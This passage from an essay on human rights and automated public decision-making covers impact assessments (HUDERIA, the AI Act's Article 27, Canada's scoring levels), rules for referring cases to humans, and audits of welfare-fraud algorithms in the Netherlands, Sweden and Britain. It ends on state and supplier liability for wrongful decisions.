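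HUDERIA is not binding, even on states that join the Council of Europe's AI treaty, although the treaty itself requires them to assess risks. It also leaves many choices to the team, including how to combine the four estimates and whether to consult anyone. HUDERIA grew out of a more directive proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). That proposal included a questionnaire that would automatically produce a list of actions the team had to take, and it called for a structured argument, with evidence, that the finished system met its goals. The adopted version is easier to fit into different legal systems, but it also allows a team that wants an easy assessment to largely design its own.

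The Dutch government's Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment follows the legal test for limiting a right more closely. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021. A mixed team of officials, lawyers and technical staff discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and methods it would use, and how people would use the output. The team then identifies which rights the algorithm affects and how seriously, and considers whether the algorithm is suitable, necessary and proportionate to its aim. The assessment began as a voluntary tool, but in 2022 the lower house of parliament asked the government to make such assessments compulsory before authorities use algorithms to evaluate people.

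### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require only some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. They are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to recruit staff will not have to do one.

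The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which people the system is likely to affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer must complete this assessment before first use, update it when the facts change and send the results to the national supervisory authority.

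The authority does not have to approve the assessment, and Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to consider whether to use AI at all. The housing agency could therefore describe the risk that its software will attach the wrong salary to a tenant's file, promise a complaints form and go ahead, although it would still have to obey the GDPR and human rights law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI has made the duty lighter. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), a deployer may refer to the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office, the European Commission body that helps to enforce the Act, must also provide a questionnaire that lets deployers comply "in a simplified manner". These changes sensibly reduce repetition, but a data protection assessment may contain little about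 a claimant's right to be heard, and an official whose form is already half completed may not notice what is missing.

The Omnibus also postponed Article 27 and the Act's other duties for such systems to December 2027, and many public authorities have longer to comply (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). *AI Omnibus*, from the European non-profit law centre ECNL, predicts that providers will rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline.

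### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties the result of the assessment to specific safeguards. It binds federal departments and makes the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for compliance. It also covers software that only assists an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign the decision.

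Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in a version dated 28 May 2026, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps it has taken to reduce risk. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points. A project that scores up to 25% of that maximum is at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and above 75% at Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for reducing risk may deduct 15% from its risk score.

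In the 2023 version of the directive, software could decide alone at Levels I and II, while at Levels III and IV a human had to take part in the process and make the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. Human involvement still increases with the level. Projects at Levels II to IV also need a review by outside experts or other qualified people.

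A fixed scale is predictable, but it can give odd results. Suppose the housing agency's software scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts the project at Level III. With 61 points for reducing risk, the project stays at Level III, but with 62 its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, that one-point difference would have determined whether a human had to make the final decision.

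Adding up the points can also obscure a serious harm. The questions about effects on people are worth at most 52 points, and the one about the type of decision is worth 8. A project that scored the maximum on both and zero elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. A real project would score some points elsewhere, but the example shows how a low-risk design and tidy data can offset a grave effect on the person. HUDERIA avoids this problem by considering grave harm separately, but it leaves more to judgement.

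Another weakness is the instruction to "select the lowest score option" when a department doesn't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about steps that reduce risk, because the department gets no credit for them. But for questions about the risks themselves, a department that has never checked whether its data are biased could get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

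### Do assessments change decisions?

The evidence on this is thin, and much of it concerns Canada. In the third review of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, officials at the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed requiring departments to publish their assessments before a system goes live and to explain why they wanted to automate. The government adopted both changes in 2023. Until then, a department could wait to publish its assessment until the system was running, which was too late for outsiders to influence the launch.

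Departments also had trouble knowing what was good enough. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told Canadian MPs that people looked for a standard to meet but nobody had developed one. Without one, a department can complete every section and still not know whether its system is acceptable.

The published record can't show how often assessments change or stop a project. A Canadian department completes the questionnaire when it starts to design a system and again before launch, but it only has to publish the final version, so outsiders do not see what changed between the two. They also rarely hear about projects that a department dropped after the first assessment, though the assessment may have been most useful there. If 100 projects begin an assessment and 10 stop because of it, the public sees 90 completed forms and may conclude that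 assessments never stop a project. Publishing both versions, with a short note on each abandoned project, would help researchers judge what effect the assessments have.

Even a correct answer may have no effect if the people in charge ignore it. In 2014, government lawyers in Australia advised that averaging people's annual income was inconsistent with the law, but the Robodebt scheme, which used this method, went ahead the next year.

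Lawsuits have sometimes succeeded where internal checks did not. Britain's Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications, but insisted that the tool neither decided any of them nor breached equality law. According to *When is a decision automated?*, the Home Office promised to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a challenge to it. An organisation's assessment of a system it wants is probably most useful when someone outside the organisation can read it and has the power to act on it.

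### When a case should go to a human

If the agency goes ahead, it still has to choose which cases its officials will review. A simple rule is to send a case to an official when the expected reduction in harm is worth more than the review costs. Computer scientists study versions of this problem as "learning to defer".

Let *m* be the probability that the machine gets a case wrong, *h* the probability that the human does, *H* the harm of an error and *c* the cost of a review. The expected cost of leaving the case to the machine is *m* × *H*. The expected cost of sending it to a human is *h* × *H* + *c*. The human is the better choice when

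(*m* − *h*) × *H* > *c*.

If a wrong decision does €5,000 of harm and a human review costs €50, the review is worth its cost only if the human is more than one percentage point (50 ÷ 5,000) less likely to err than the AI. The table applies this rule to 10,000 invented claims. The value of a review is the average harm it prevents, before subtracting its cost.

| Type of claim | Number | Machine's error rate | Official's error rate | Value of a review | Who decides |
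|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 0.5% | 1% | −€25 | Machine |
| Less clear | 1,600 | 2% | 1.5% | €25 | Machine |
| Doubtful | 400 | 20% | 8% | €600 | Official |

The machine alone would make 152 mistakes, and the officials alone would make 136. Under the rule, there would be 104 mistakes, and officials would review only 400 claims. The total cost of harm and reviews would be €540,000 under the rule, compared with €760,000 for the machine alone and €1.18 million for the officials alone.

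The official's error rate has to come from tests on the same type of claim, under real working conditions. Officials who are right 98% of the time on ordinary files may do much worse on doubtful ones, or may just follow the machine's advice. If they always follow it, *m* and *h* are equal and the agency spends €50 on an approval that does not reduce errors.

The calculation should also include the harm caused by delay. If a review makes a claimant wait two weeks and this does her €100 of harm, the total cost of the review is €150 and the threshold rises to three percentage points. An agency that counts only its own staff costs will make too many claimants wait for a review.

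A more serious weakness is that the rule relies on the agency's estimate of the machine's chance of error, which is based on records that may be wrong. The tenant with a namesake's salary in her file looks like a clear refusal because her recorded income is far above the limit, so the rule would let the machine decide her case.

Her objection should change that, because it is new evidence. Suppose that one in ten people who object to a "clear" refusal is right, and that officials who hear the objections get 4% of them wrong. A review then cuts the chance of error from 10% to 4%, which is worth €300. So even an agency that cared only about costs would have reason to have a human review a case when the claimant objects. The agency should also check some clear cases at random, since not everyone objects.

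### Why a right is more than a cost

In the table, officials would make eight fewer mistakes than the machine on the 1,600 less clear claims. Reviewing these claims would cost €80,000, or €10,000 for each mistake avoided, so the rule leaves them to the machine. No agency can investigate every claim until all doubt is gone, and the law does not require it, though it may seem wrong to let eight families suffer to save money.

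American courts openly weigh costs in such cases. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure the state owes a person depends on what that person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. This is close to the referral rule. The Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before the state cut off welfare, because the recipient might have nothing to live on while waiting for one.

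Costs alone are still not enough, partly because of how an agency is likely to measure harm. If it uses the amount of the benefit, a claimant who stands to lose €5,000 gets a review once the official is more than one percentage point better than the machine. For a claimant who stands to lose €1,000, the official must be more than five points better. Yet the second claimant may be poorer and suffer more from losing the money. Under the same method, people with the cheapest homes would get the least attention.

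A total also does not show who suffers the errors. If most of the eight families belong to one ethnic group, the total is the same, but the agency may be breaking discrimination law.

Putting a higher price on errors doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agency values the harm at €5 million to reflect how seriously it takes a certain right. If the machine is even slightly more accurate than the official, the higher figure makes the rule favour the machine more strongly. No price can express the view that a human should pass sentence even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. That view has to be a separate limit, which is why the agency must decide what should stay human before any testing. Absolute rights should not be priced at all, since a state may not torture anyone however much money it would save.

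Under HUDERIA, the team considers separately whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks and whether using it is incompatible with human rights. A system whose benefits outweigh its risks can still be incompatible with human rights.

The referral rule is therefore best used only to choose between options that human rights law allows. The agency might use it to decide which of two lawful levels of checking a claim receives. It could not use the rule to deny the tenant a hearing because hearings cost more than they save, or to refuse to correct her file because the sum is small. Paying €5,000 in compensation for a mistake does not entitle the agency to repeat it.

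### A machine that may grant but not refuse

Some errors in a benefits office do more harm than others. If a wrongful refusal does €5,000 of harm and a wrongful payment costs the public €600, a proposed refusal should go to an official whose error rate is more than one percentage point lower than the machine's. A proposed payment should go to an official only if that gap is more than 8.3 points. In practice, this is close to a simpler rule that lets the machine grant claims but leaves refusals to a human.

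Concern for people's rights also supports a stricter rule for refusals than for approvals. A refusal takes something from the person and calls for reasons and a hearing, while few people need protection from receiving what they asked for. In a volume edited by Hofmann and Pflücke (2024), the legal scholar Oriol Mir treats the distinction between favourable and unfavourable automated decisions as relevant to EU administration. The general ban that Brennan and colleagues proposed for Australia, with its exception for decisions that clearly benefit the person, rested on a similar idea. The asymmetric rule is also easy for staff to remember and for a court to check.

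Allowing a machine to grant claims but not refuse them works only if the agency defines a refusal by its effect. Suspending a payment, demanding money back or leaving a claim undecided for six months can each hurt the tenant as much as a formal refusal. An official must also assess the claims that the machine does not grant, because if she simply signs the refusals, the machine is in effect making them.

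Under this rule some claimants have to wait, and some groups may wait more than others. If the machine grants a smaller share of one minority's claims because their income records have gaps, eligible people in that group will wait weeks for an official while others get their money the same day. The agency therefore needs enough officials to keep the queue short, and a deadline after which it makes at least a provisional payment.

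Wrongful payments can also hurt claimants. A family overpaid by €300 a month for two years owes €7,200, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, repayment demands pushed many families into serious financial hardship. An agency that lets software grant claims freely should check a sample soon after payment and limit how much it can recover from people who told the truth.

Letting software make only the favourable decisions doesn't protect people when there isn't enough for everyone. Nowak adopts this rule for software that would help to distribute humanitarian aid. The software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". But if the money covers 500 households, the household that the software ranks 900th will get nothing, even though nobody has rejected it. The same is true of jobs, school places and social housing, where accepting one person means refusing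 another. In these cases, a human has to examine how the software ranks people, including those near the bottom of the list.

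## How can a running delegation be audited against human rights?

A delegation that does well in a trial can still go wrong in daily use. In 2024 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, began matching its Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had left the country. In the pilot, 54% of the matches it investigated were ineligible claimants. In the first full rollout, in 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and that share fell to 38%, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* reports that HMRC had suspended payments to more than 8,000 eligible claimants without warning.

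HMRC had overlooked people who travel from Northern Ireland to Dublin Airport. British records may suggest that a parent who flies out of Belfast and comes home through Dublin never returned. An HMRC official said the pilot may have had too few cases to reveal the problem, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The official also said that the travel data should only start an enquiry, not determine eligibility.

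HMRC matched records without using an AI model, but housing benefit software could fail in the same way. An assessment made before use can miss mistakes that appear only at full scale, so the agency also needs an audit, which compares what its software and staff do with what the law requires.

### From duties to evidence

A duty such as equal treatment is too general to check directly. Leslie and colleagues proposed breaking such duties down with a structured argument they call an assurance case. The deployer takes a goal such as fairness, names the properties the system needs to reach it, acts to give the system those properties, and collects evidence of each action. An auditor can work in reverse, starting by asking to see the evidence.

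| Duty | Question for the housing agency | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Which provision lets software do this task, and does the software do only that? | The statute, the written authority and the record of software changes |
| Equal treatment | Does the software wrongly refuse or flag some groups more often? | Error rates by group, from a random sample |
| Reasons | Can the claimant tell which fact to contest? | A random sample of decision letters, compared with the files |
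| Remedy | How many people appeal, how many win and how long do they wait? | Appeal and reversal rates, and dates of back payments |
| Human review | Could the official disagree, and did the official examine the case? | Logs of time, documents opened and overrides, plus test files |

The written authority has to cover the software as it runs today. If a housing statute changed in April but engineers last updated the software's rules in January, the auditor has found a likely breach before reviewing any claims.

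To check the reasons given for refusals, the auditor might sample 100 refusal letters and ask a colleague who has not seen the files what each claimant would have to disprove. If the tenant's letter gives her income as the reason, the auditor can test whether this was the true reason by lowering the income in a copy of her file and running the software again. If the result is still "refuse", something else also counted against her and the letter should have mentioned it.

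Appeal figures are easy to misread because they cover only the people who appealed. Suppose 40 of 2,000 refused claimants appeal and 20 of them win. The reversal rate is 50%, but an auditor can learn little from it about the 1,960 who did not appeal. If a thorough check of a random sample suggests that 5% of all refusals, or about 100, were wrong, then appeals have corrected only about a fifth of the mistakes.

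Time logs can prove that a review was inadequate but not that it was good. An official who closed a file after 40 seconds without opening the payslips in it did not examine the case. If the file stayed open for 15 minutes, the official may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

### The records an audit needs

For each case, the agency has to keep the version of the software, the data as they stood that day, the output, the letter and the result of any complaint. If an official took part, the agency should also record who they were, how long they spent, which documents they opened, any view they formed before seeing the output, and their reasons for the final decision. For the system as a whole, the auditor needs the legal authority, the supplier's contract, the impact assessments, all test results, a list of everyone with access and a dated note of every change.

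Keeping the original data matters to the tenant. If the agency corrects her salary by overwriting the old figure, nobody can later show that it refused her because of the income of someone with the same name.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since six months of logs would have covered only about an eighth of the time Robodebt ran.

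The EFF, an American digital rights organisation, argues in its guide to Inter-American human rights standards that states should by default publish contracts, minutes and other documents about the decision to adopt a system. It says they should also disclose performance figures and impact assessments.

### Why an override rate proves little

An override rate doesn't prove that officials think for themselves, though an agency may offer it as proof. Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, and officials override 200. The override rate is 2% whether they found every mistake or chose files at random. If they chose at random, they would correct about 4 mistakes and overturn about 196 sound recommendations, leaving about 392 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if they had overridden none.

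An auditor can learn a little more from a long run of files without any overrides. If officials override a share *r* of recommendations, the chance of seeing no overrides in 300 files is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This chance drops below 5% once *r* is above about 1%, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the underlying rate is below about 1%. For other large samples, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of files.

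Whether such a low rate is worrying depends on how often the software is wrong. If a random sample puts its error rate at 4%, the 300 files should have contained about 12 mistakes, and the officials probably catch no more than a quarter of them. If the error rate is only 0.3%, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to correct in about 40% of batches of 300 files.

### Planting files with known errors

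A better test is to give officials dummy cases for which the auditor knows the right answer. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

The auditor invents claimants, builds a complete file for each and plants a mistake, such as a recorded salary that the payslips contradict. The files join the officials' normal queue, with the software's recommendation attached. A block in the system stops any letter or payment, so no real person receives a wrong decision. The test takes staff time, since checking 60 files properly at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours.

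If officials catch 12 of the 60 mistakes, their catch rate in the test is 20%. The sample is small, so the auditor should also calculate a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of files and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 60, the range is about 12% to 32%.

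This range is imprecise but still useful. If the software wrongly proposes to refuse 400 people, officials with a catch rate in that range would catch between 48 and 128 of the errors. Even at the top of the range, 272 people would be wrongly refused, so the agency could not rely on its reviewers as the main protection. The auditor would need about 250 files to estimate a rate near 20% to within five percentage points.

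The test also needs dummy files without mistakes, because an official who rejects every recommendation would catch every error. If officials override 12 of 60 faulty recommendations and 11 of 60 sound ones, they probably cannot tell the two apart.

The auditor can also plant the same mistakes under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, to see whether officials overlook more errors about a minority. This requires a larger test, because if officials catch 15 of 60 mistakes under majority names and 9 of 60 under minority names, the difference could easily be chance. Sixty files are also too few to rank ten officials who see six each, because an official with a true catch rate of 20% would miss all six mistakes about a quarter of the time.

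The calculated range assumes that the files are independent and typical. If three officials handle them all, the result mostly describes those three. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high, so the auditor should plant the types of mistake found in real appeals and random checks.

### What official audits have found

State auditors have tended to begin with management and records. The Netherlands Court of Audit introduced a framework for auditing government algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied the framework to nine systems then in use, which it had selected partly for their risks and effect on the public.

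According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements. They were used to judge whether drivers were medically fit, match traffic fines to vehicles and check benefit payments. One of the other six was a police system that forecast where and when incidents were likely, which the police did not check for bias. Another judged passport photographs, but the office responsible for identity data had outsourced the software and could not verify for itself that the judgments were correct.

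Another of the nine algorithms paid housing benefit automatically to applicants who met all the conditions and sent the remaining cases to an official, much like the rule that a machine may grant but not refuse. This division of work is sensible, but the court still found weak controls over the system. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to their algorithm and its data, so an outsider or a careless employee could corrupt a claimant's record.

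This kind of audit shows whether an organisation is in control of its system, but a pass does not prove that the decisions are right. The court also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When one Dutch agency stopped using software to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Auditors may also struggle to find out which systems exist. In a follow-up, the same court counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, and only 5% were in the official register.

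A more recent Dutch inquiry examined a system's content as well as its management. On 12 February 2026, the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published a report on OxRec, an algorithm that estimates how likely a suspect or convict is to reoffend. The probation service used it about 44,000 times a year when advising judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

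The inspectorate found that formulas in OxRec had been swapped and that about a quarter of its advice was wrong. According to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, OxRec's data were also out of date and came from a different group of people. The tool used income and a neighbourhood score without the justification required under Dutch equality standards.

The probation service had told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as "flipping a coin". That would discourage them from overriding OxRec, and an auditor who looked only at the override logs would not know why overrides were rare. The service replied that the tool did not replace professional judgement and worked as a "mirror" for it, according to the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026). The service has since paused OxRec. Four days after the report, the impact assessment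 field was still blank in the tool's public entry, the Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, use OxRec to examine where the AI Act draws the line between traditional statistics and AI. Whether OxRec counts as AI affects which rules apply to it, but the ban on discrimination applies either way.

### Changing one fact at a time

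Someone who has the software can test it directly. Journalists did this with a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model calculated a risk score for each person from 315 pieces of information, and each year the city selected the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000.

Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, describes the method in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The journalists made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged and scored both copies. People recorded as women were 1.25 times as likely to land in the high-risk group as those recorded as men. When the journalists varied language skills instead, people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely to land there as people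 with good Dutch. Language is a close proxy for ethnic origin among Dutch welfare recipients.

This test isolates the effect of a single characteristic, which a comparison of real men and women cannot do. But it can produce profiles that hardly exist in reality, such as a 60-year-old with a newborn child, where the model's behaviour matters less. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

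They also found faults that would have worried an auditor even before any test for bias. Age influenced the score more than anything else, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding breaches. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, checks on people the model picked would find one in about 32%, so about two-thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong.

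Rotterdam's code contained a check for whether certain groups were over-represented among people with high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the check. An auditor should therefore ask for dated test results, because the existence of a test doesn't show that anyone ran it.

The Rotterdam journalists could show that the model gave women higher scores, but without the outcomes of the investigations they could not show whether it was wrong about women more often.

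### One model, four verdicts

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select new welfare applications for investigation. The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which explicitly stated gender, ethnicity or another protected characteristic, and staff could see how it reached a score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the original version treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. An applicant counts as wrongly flagged if the reviewing officials saw nothing worth investigating.

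| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

All the figures are correct, but a city could quote the last row to defend the model, and a critic could quote any of the other rows against it.

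Measures like these conflict when problems are more common in one group's applications than in another's. For example, one group of 1,000 applicants might have 100 problem applications and another group of 1,000 might have 200. If the model finds 80% of the problems in each group and half of its flags are wrong in each, it wrongly flags 80 of the 900 blameless people in the first group (9%) and 160 of the 800 in the second (20%). With this model, the city could close that gap only by missing more of the problems in the second group or by making its flags less reliable in the first.

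The true rates are also uncertain, because officials decide what counts as a problem. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If officials judged foreigners' applications more harshly, the model would seem more accurate about foreigners than it was.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. For human rights, the share of blameless applicants who are flagged seems at least as important, because it measures the risk to someone who has done nothing wrong. An auditor should report all four measures, and the deployer should choose its main measure and explain the choice before seeing the results.

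The city then adjusted the weights of past cases in the training data. This almost eliminated the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but widened a gap that put full-time parents at a disadvantage. The pilot's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach, citing the city's bias analysis.

Between June and August 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on all new applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found something hardly rose. In November the city announced it was shelving the project.

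Amsterdam deserves credit for stopping the pilot, and its experience shows why an audit has to continue after a system passes its first tests. Because the model screened every application, the city could no longer compare it with the old procedure. The city could have avoided this by having officials handle a random fifth of the applications in the old way, which would have shown whether the model treated women worse than city staff did at the time.

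### When an agency sets its own pass mark

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to select parents for checks on a benefit that pays them to stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 checks from 2017. The model chose 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group of parents actually makes mistakes.

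Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. It was also right slightly less often about the women it selected than about the men. Both measures therefore indicate bias against women.

The measures conflict for people with a foreign background, as they did in Amsterdam. Among parents who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be checked as those with a Swedish background. But the model was right 1.2 times as often when it selected someone with a foreign background as when it selected someone with a Swedish background.

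The agency later designed its own fairness test. A group fails the first step only if its share of the people selected is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Suppose 20% of applicants have a foreign background and 38% of those selected do. They are almost two and a half times as likely as other applicants to face a check, but the model passes because 38% is less than double 20%. The second step applies only to groups that fail the first. When the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data, the model was rated acceptable.

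An auditor may also rely on a doubtful definition of wrongdoing. The Swedish agency's fraud estimates counted an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, without investigating whether the parent had meant to cheat. Nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes counted as fraudulent under that definition, but just over 6% would have with a threshold of four days. An auditor who accepted the agency's labels could calculate error rates for every group and still not know how many honest parents the agency had accused.

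### Missing data about protected groups

An agency cannot calculate error rates by ethnic background if it does not know people's backgrounds. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven Swedish authorities, including the Social Insurance Agency, the police and the tax agency. The authorities mostly relied on general measures, such as training in public-service values, and seldom analysed where their own decisions might discriminate. They were unsure how to look for discrimination without breaking data protection law.

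The audit office replied that the authorities should find out which methods are feasible, including some that need no personal data. A few authorities had already tried surveys, interviews and statistical analysis on a small scale. An outside body could also hold the sensitive data and give the agency only the totals, as the 2017 benefit data were broken down by gender, income, education and foreign background without naming anyone.

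Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for auditing. The Swedish Equality Ombudsman had received complaints of ethnic discrimination in authorities' decisions, but none had led to consequences for the authority concerned. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Neglected preventive work to counteract ethnic discrimination in decision-making* (2026), which accompanied the office's audit, concludes that the ombudsman's work in this area is ineffective.

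Some agencies measure the differences but do not publish them. In February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions assessed a model that selected benefit claims for investigation and found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic analysed. The findings became public because a legal charity obtained the assessment under freedom of information law, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

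### Who is allowed to look

Whether outsiders can audit a system often depends on luck. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, notes that Rotterdam refused to release its training data but accidentally included it in the code behind charts it sent to reporters. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused requests for three years, and journalists got their figures from its supervisory body instead.

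Deployers argue that disclosure would help people cheat or reveal a supplier's trade secrets. The risk of cheating may justify withholding the exact weight of each factor, but it is hard to see how a parent could cheat by knowing that the model wrongly flags more women than men. On trade secrets, the EFF argues that a company's commercial interests must not prevent people from understanding a decision about their rights, or society from assessing whether the system is reliable.

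As a compromise, Amsterdam kept the personal data, ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An independent auditor with a legal right of access could run the tests on the agency's premises without having to trust the agency's figures.

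Independence does not give an auditor the power to change anything. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the police and migration service's response to its 2022 findings particularly worrying. HMRC was more receptive, and its chief executive told Parliament's Treasury committee that he welcomed the audit of the Child Benefit checks (Marks, 2026).

A deployer may stop using a system before a regulator can order changes to it. After reading the journalists' findings, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, began investigating the Social Insurance Agency in June 2025. The agency replied in September that it had withdrawn the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. The withdrawal protects future applicants, but parents whom the model had wrongly selected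 since 2013 did not get an answer. An audit that ends when the software is switched off also leaves people affected by its past use without an answer.

### Harms that no error rate records

The Swedish agency told the journalists that wrongly selecting people from some groups more often did not disadvantage them, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. On that view, a parent whom investigators clear has not been harmed. But Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes parents who could not pay for essentials. In Rotterdam, investigators reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes during home visits. If a claimant keeps her benefit after such a visit, the figures show a correct decision.

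An auditor who studies only decisions and appeals will miss other affected people. Someone who hears about the home visits may decide not to claim, and someone whose payment stops may borrow from a relative instead of appealing.

Interviews can reveal some of this and show the auditor what else to measure. The journalists in Rotterdam spoke to more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations, and used their accounts to choose which combinations of characteristics to test, such as a single mother with money problems. The National Audit Office also wants HMRC to be able to monitor claimants' experience in future. The housing agency's auditor could interview 30 people the software had flagged or refused, including some who gave up their claims.

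## Who answers for a wrongful decision, and how can it be contested?

An audit can show how many people a housing agency has wrongly refused help with rent, but each of them still needs someone to pay the missing money. Suppose a tenant asks why her file contains a stranger's salary. The official who signed the letter says the figure came from the software. The supplier says the agency asked for software that matches records by name, and the agency says it bought a tested product in good faith. All three may be telling the truth while the tenant remains unable to pay her rent.

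### The duty stays with the organisation

Legally, she mostly does not have to settle that argument. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely treat as customary law, a state answers for the conduct of its organs and of private bodies that the law empowers to exercise public authority, even if they exceed their instructions. In *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment in a private school, the European Court of Human Rights added that a state cannot escape responsibility by delegating its obligations to private bodies. Neither text mentions software, but it would be odd if a state could escape responsibility by delegating to a program when it cannot do so by delegating to a school.

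Data protection law has a similar effect for agencies and companies. The GDPR places the main duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, in this case the housing agency. If the agency and its supplier are both responsible for the same damage, the tenant may claim the full amount from either, and the two can then split the compensation between themselves. An organisation avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible.

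Under equality law, lack of intent is no defence for an employer whose software ranks women lower. Once a claimant in the EU establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, the Court of Justice applied this rule to a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women earned less on average, the employer had to show that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning would make a secret ranking program a legal risk for the employer that uses it, although a rejected applicant would still have to find out how women had fared on average.

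Claims against the provider are harder. A new EU directive on defective products covers software sold after 9 December 2026 and does not require the injured person to prove fault. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a missing benefit payment or a discriminatory ranking. The European Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw them. The tenant also has no contract with the provider, so in practice she has to pursue the agency.

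### The responsibility gap

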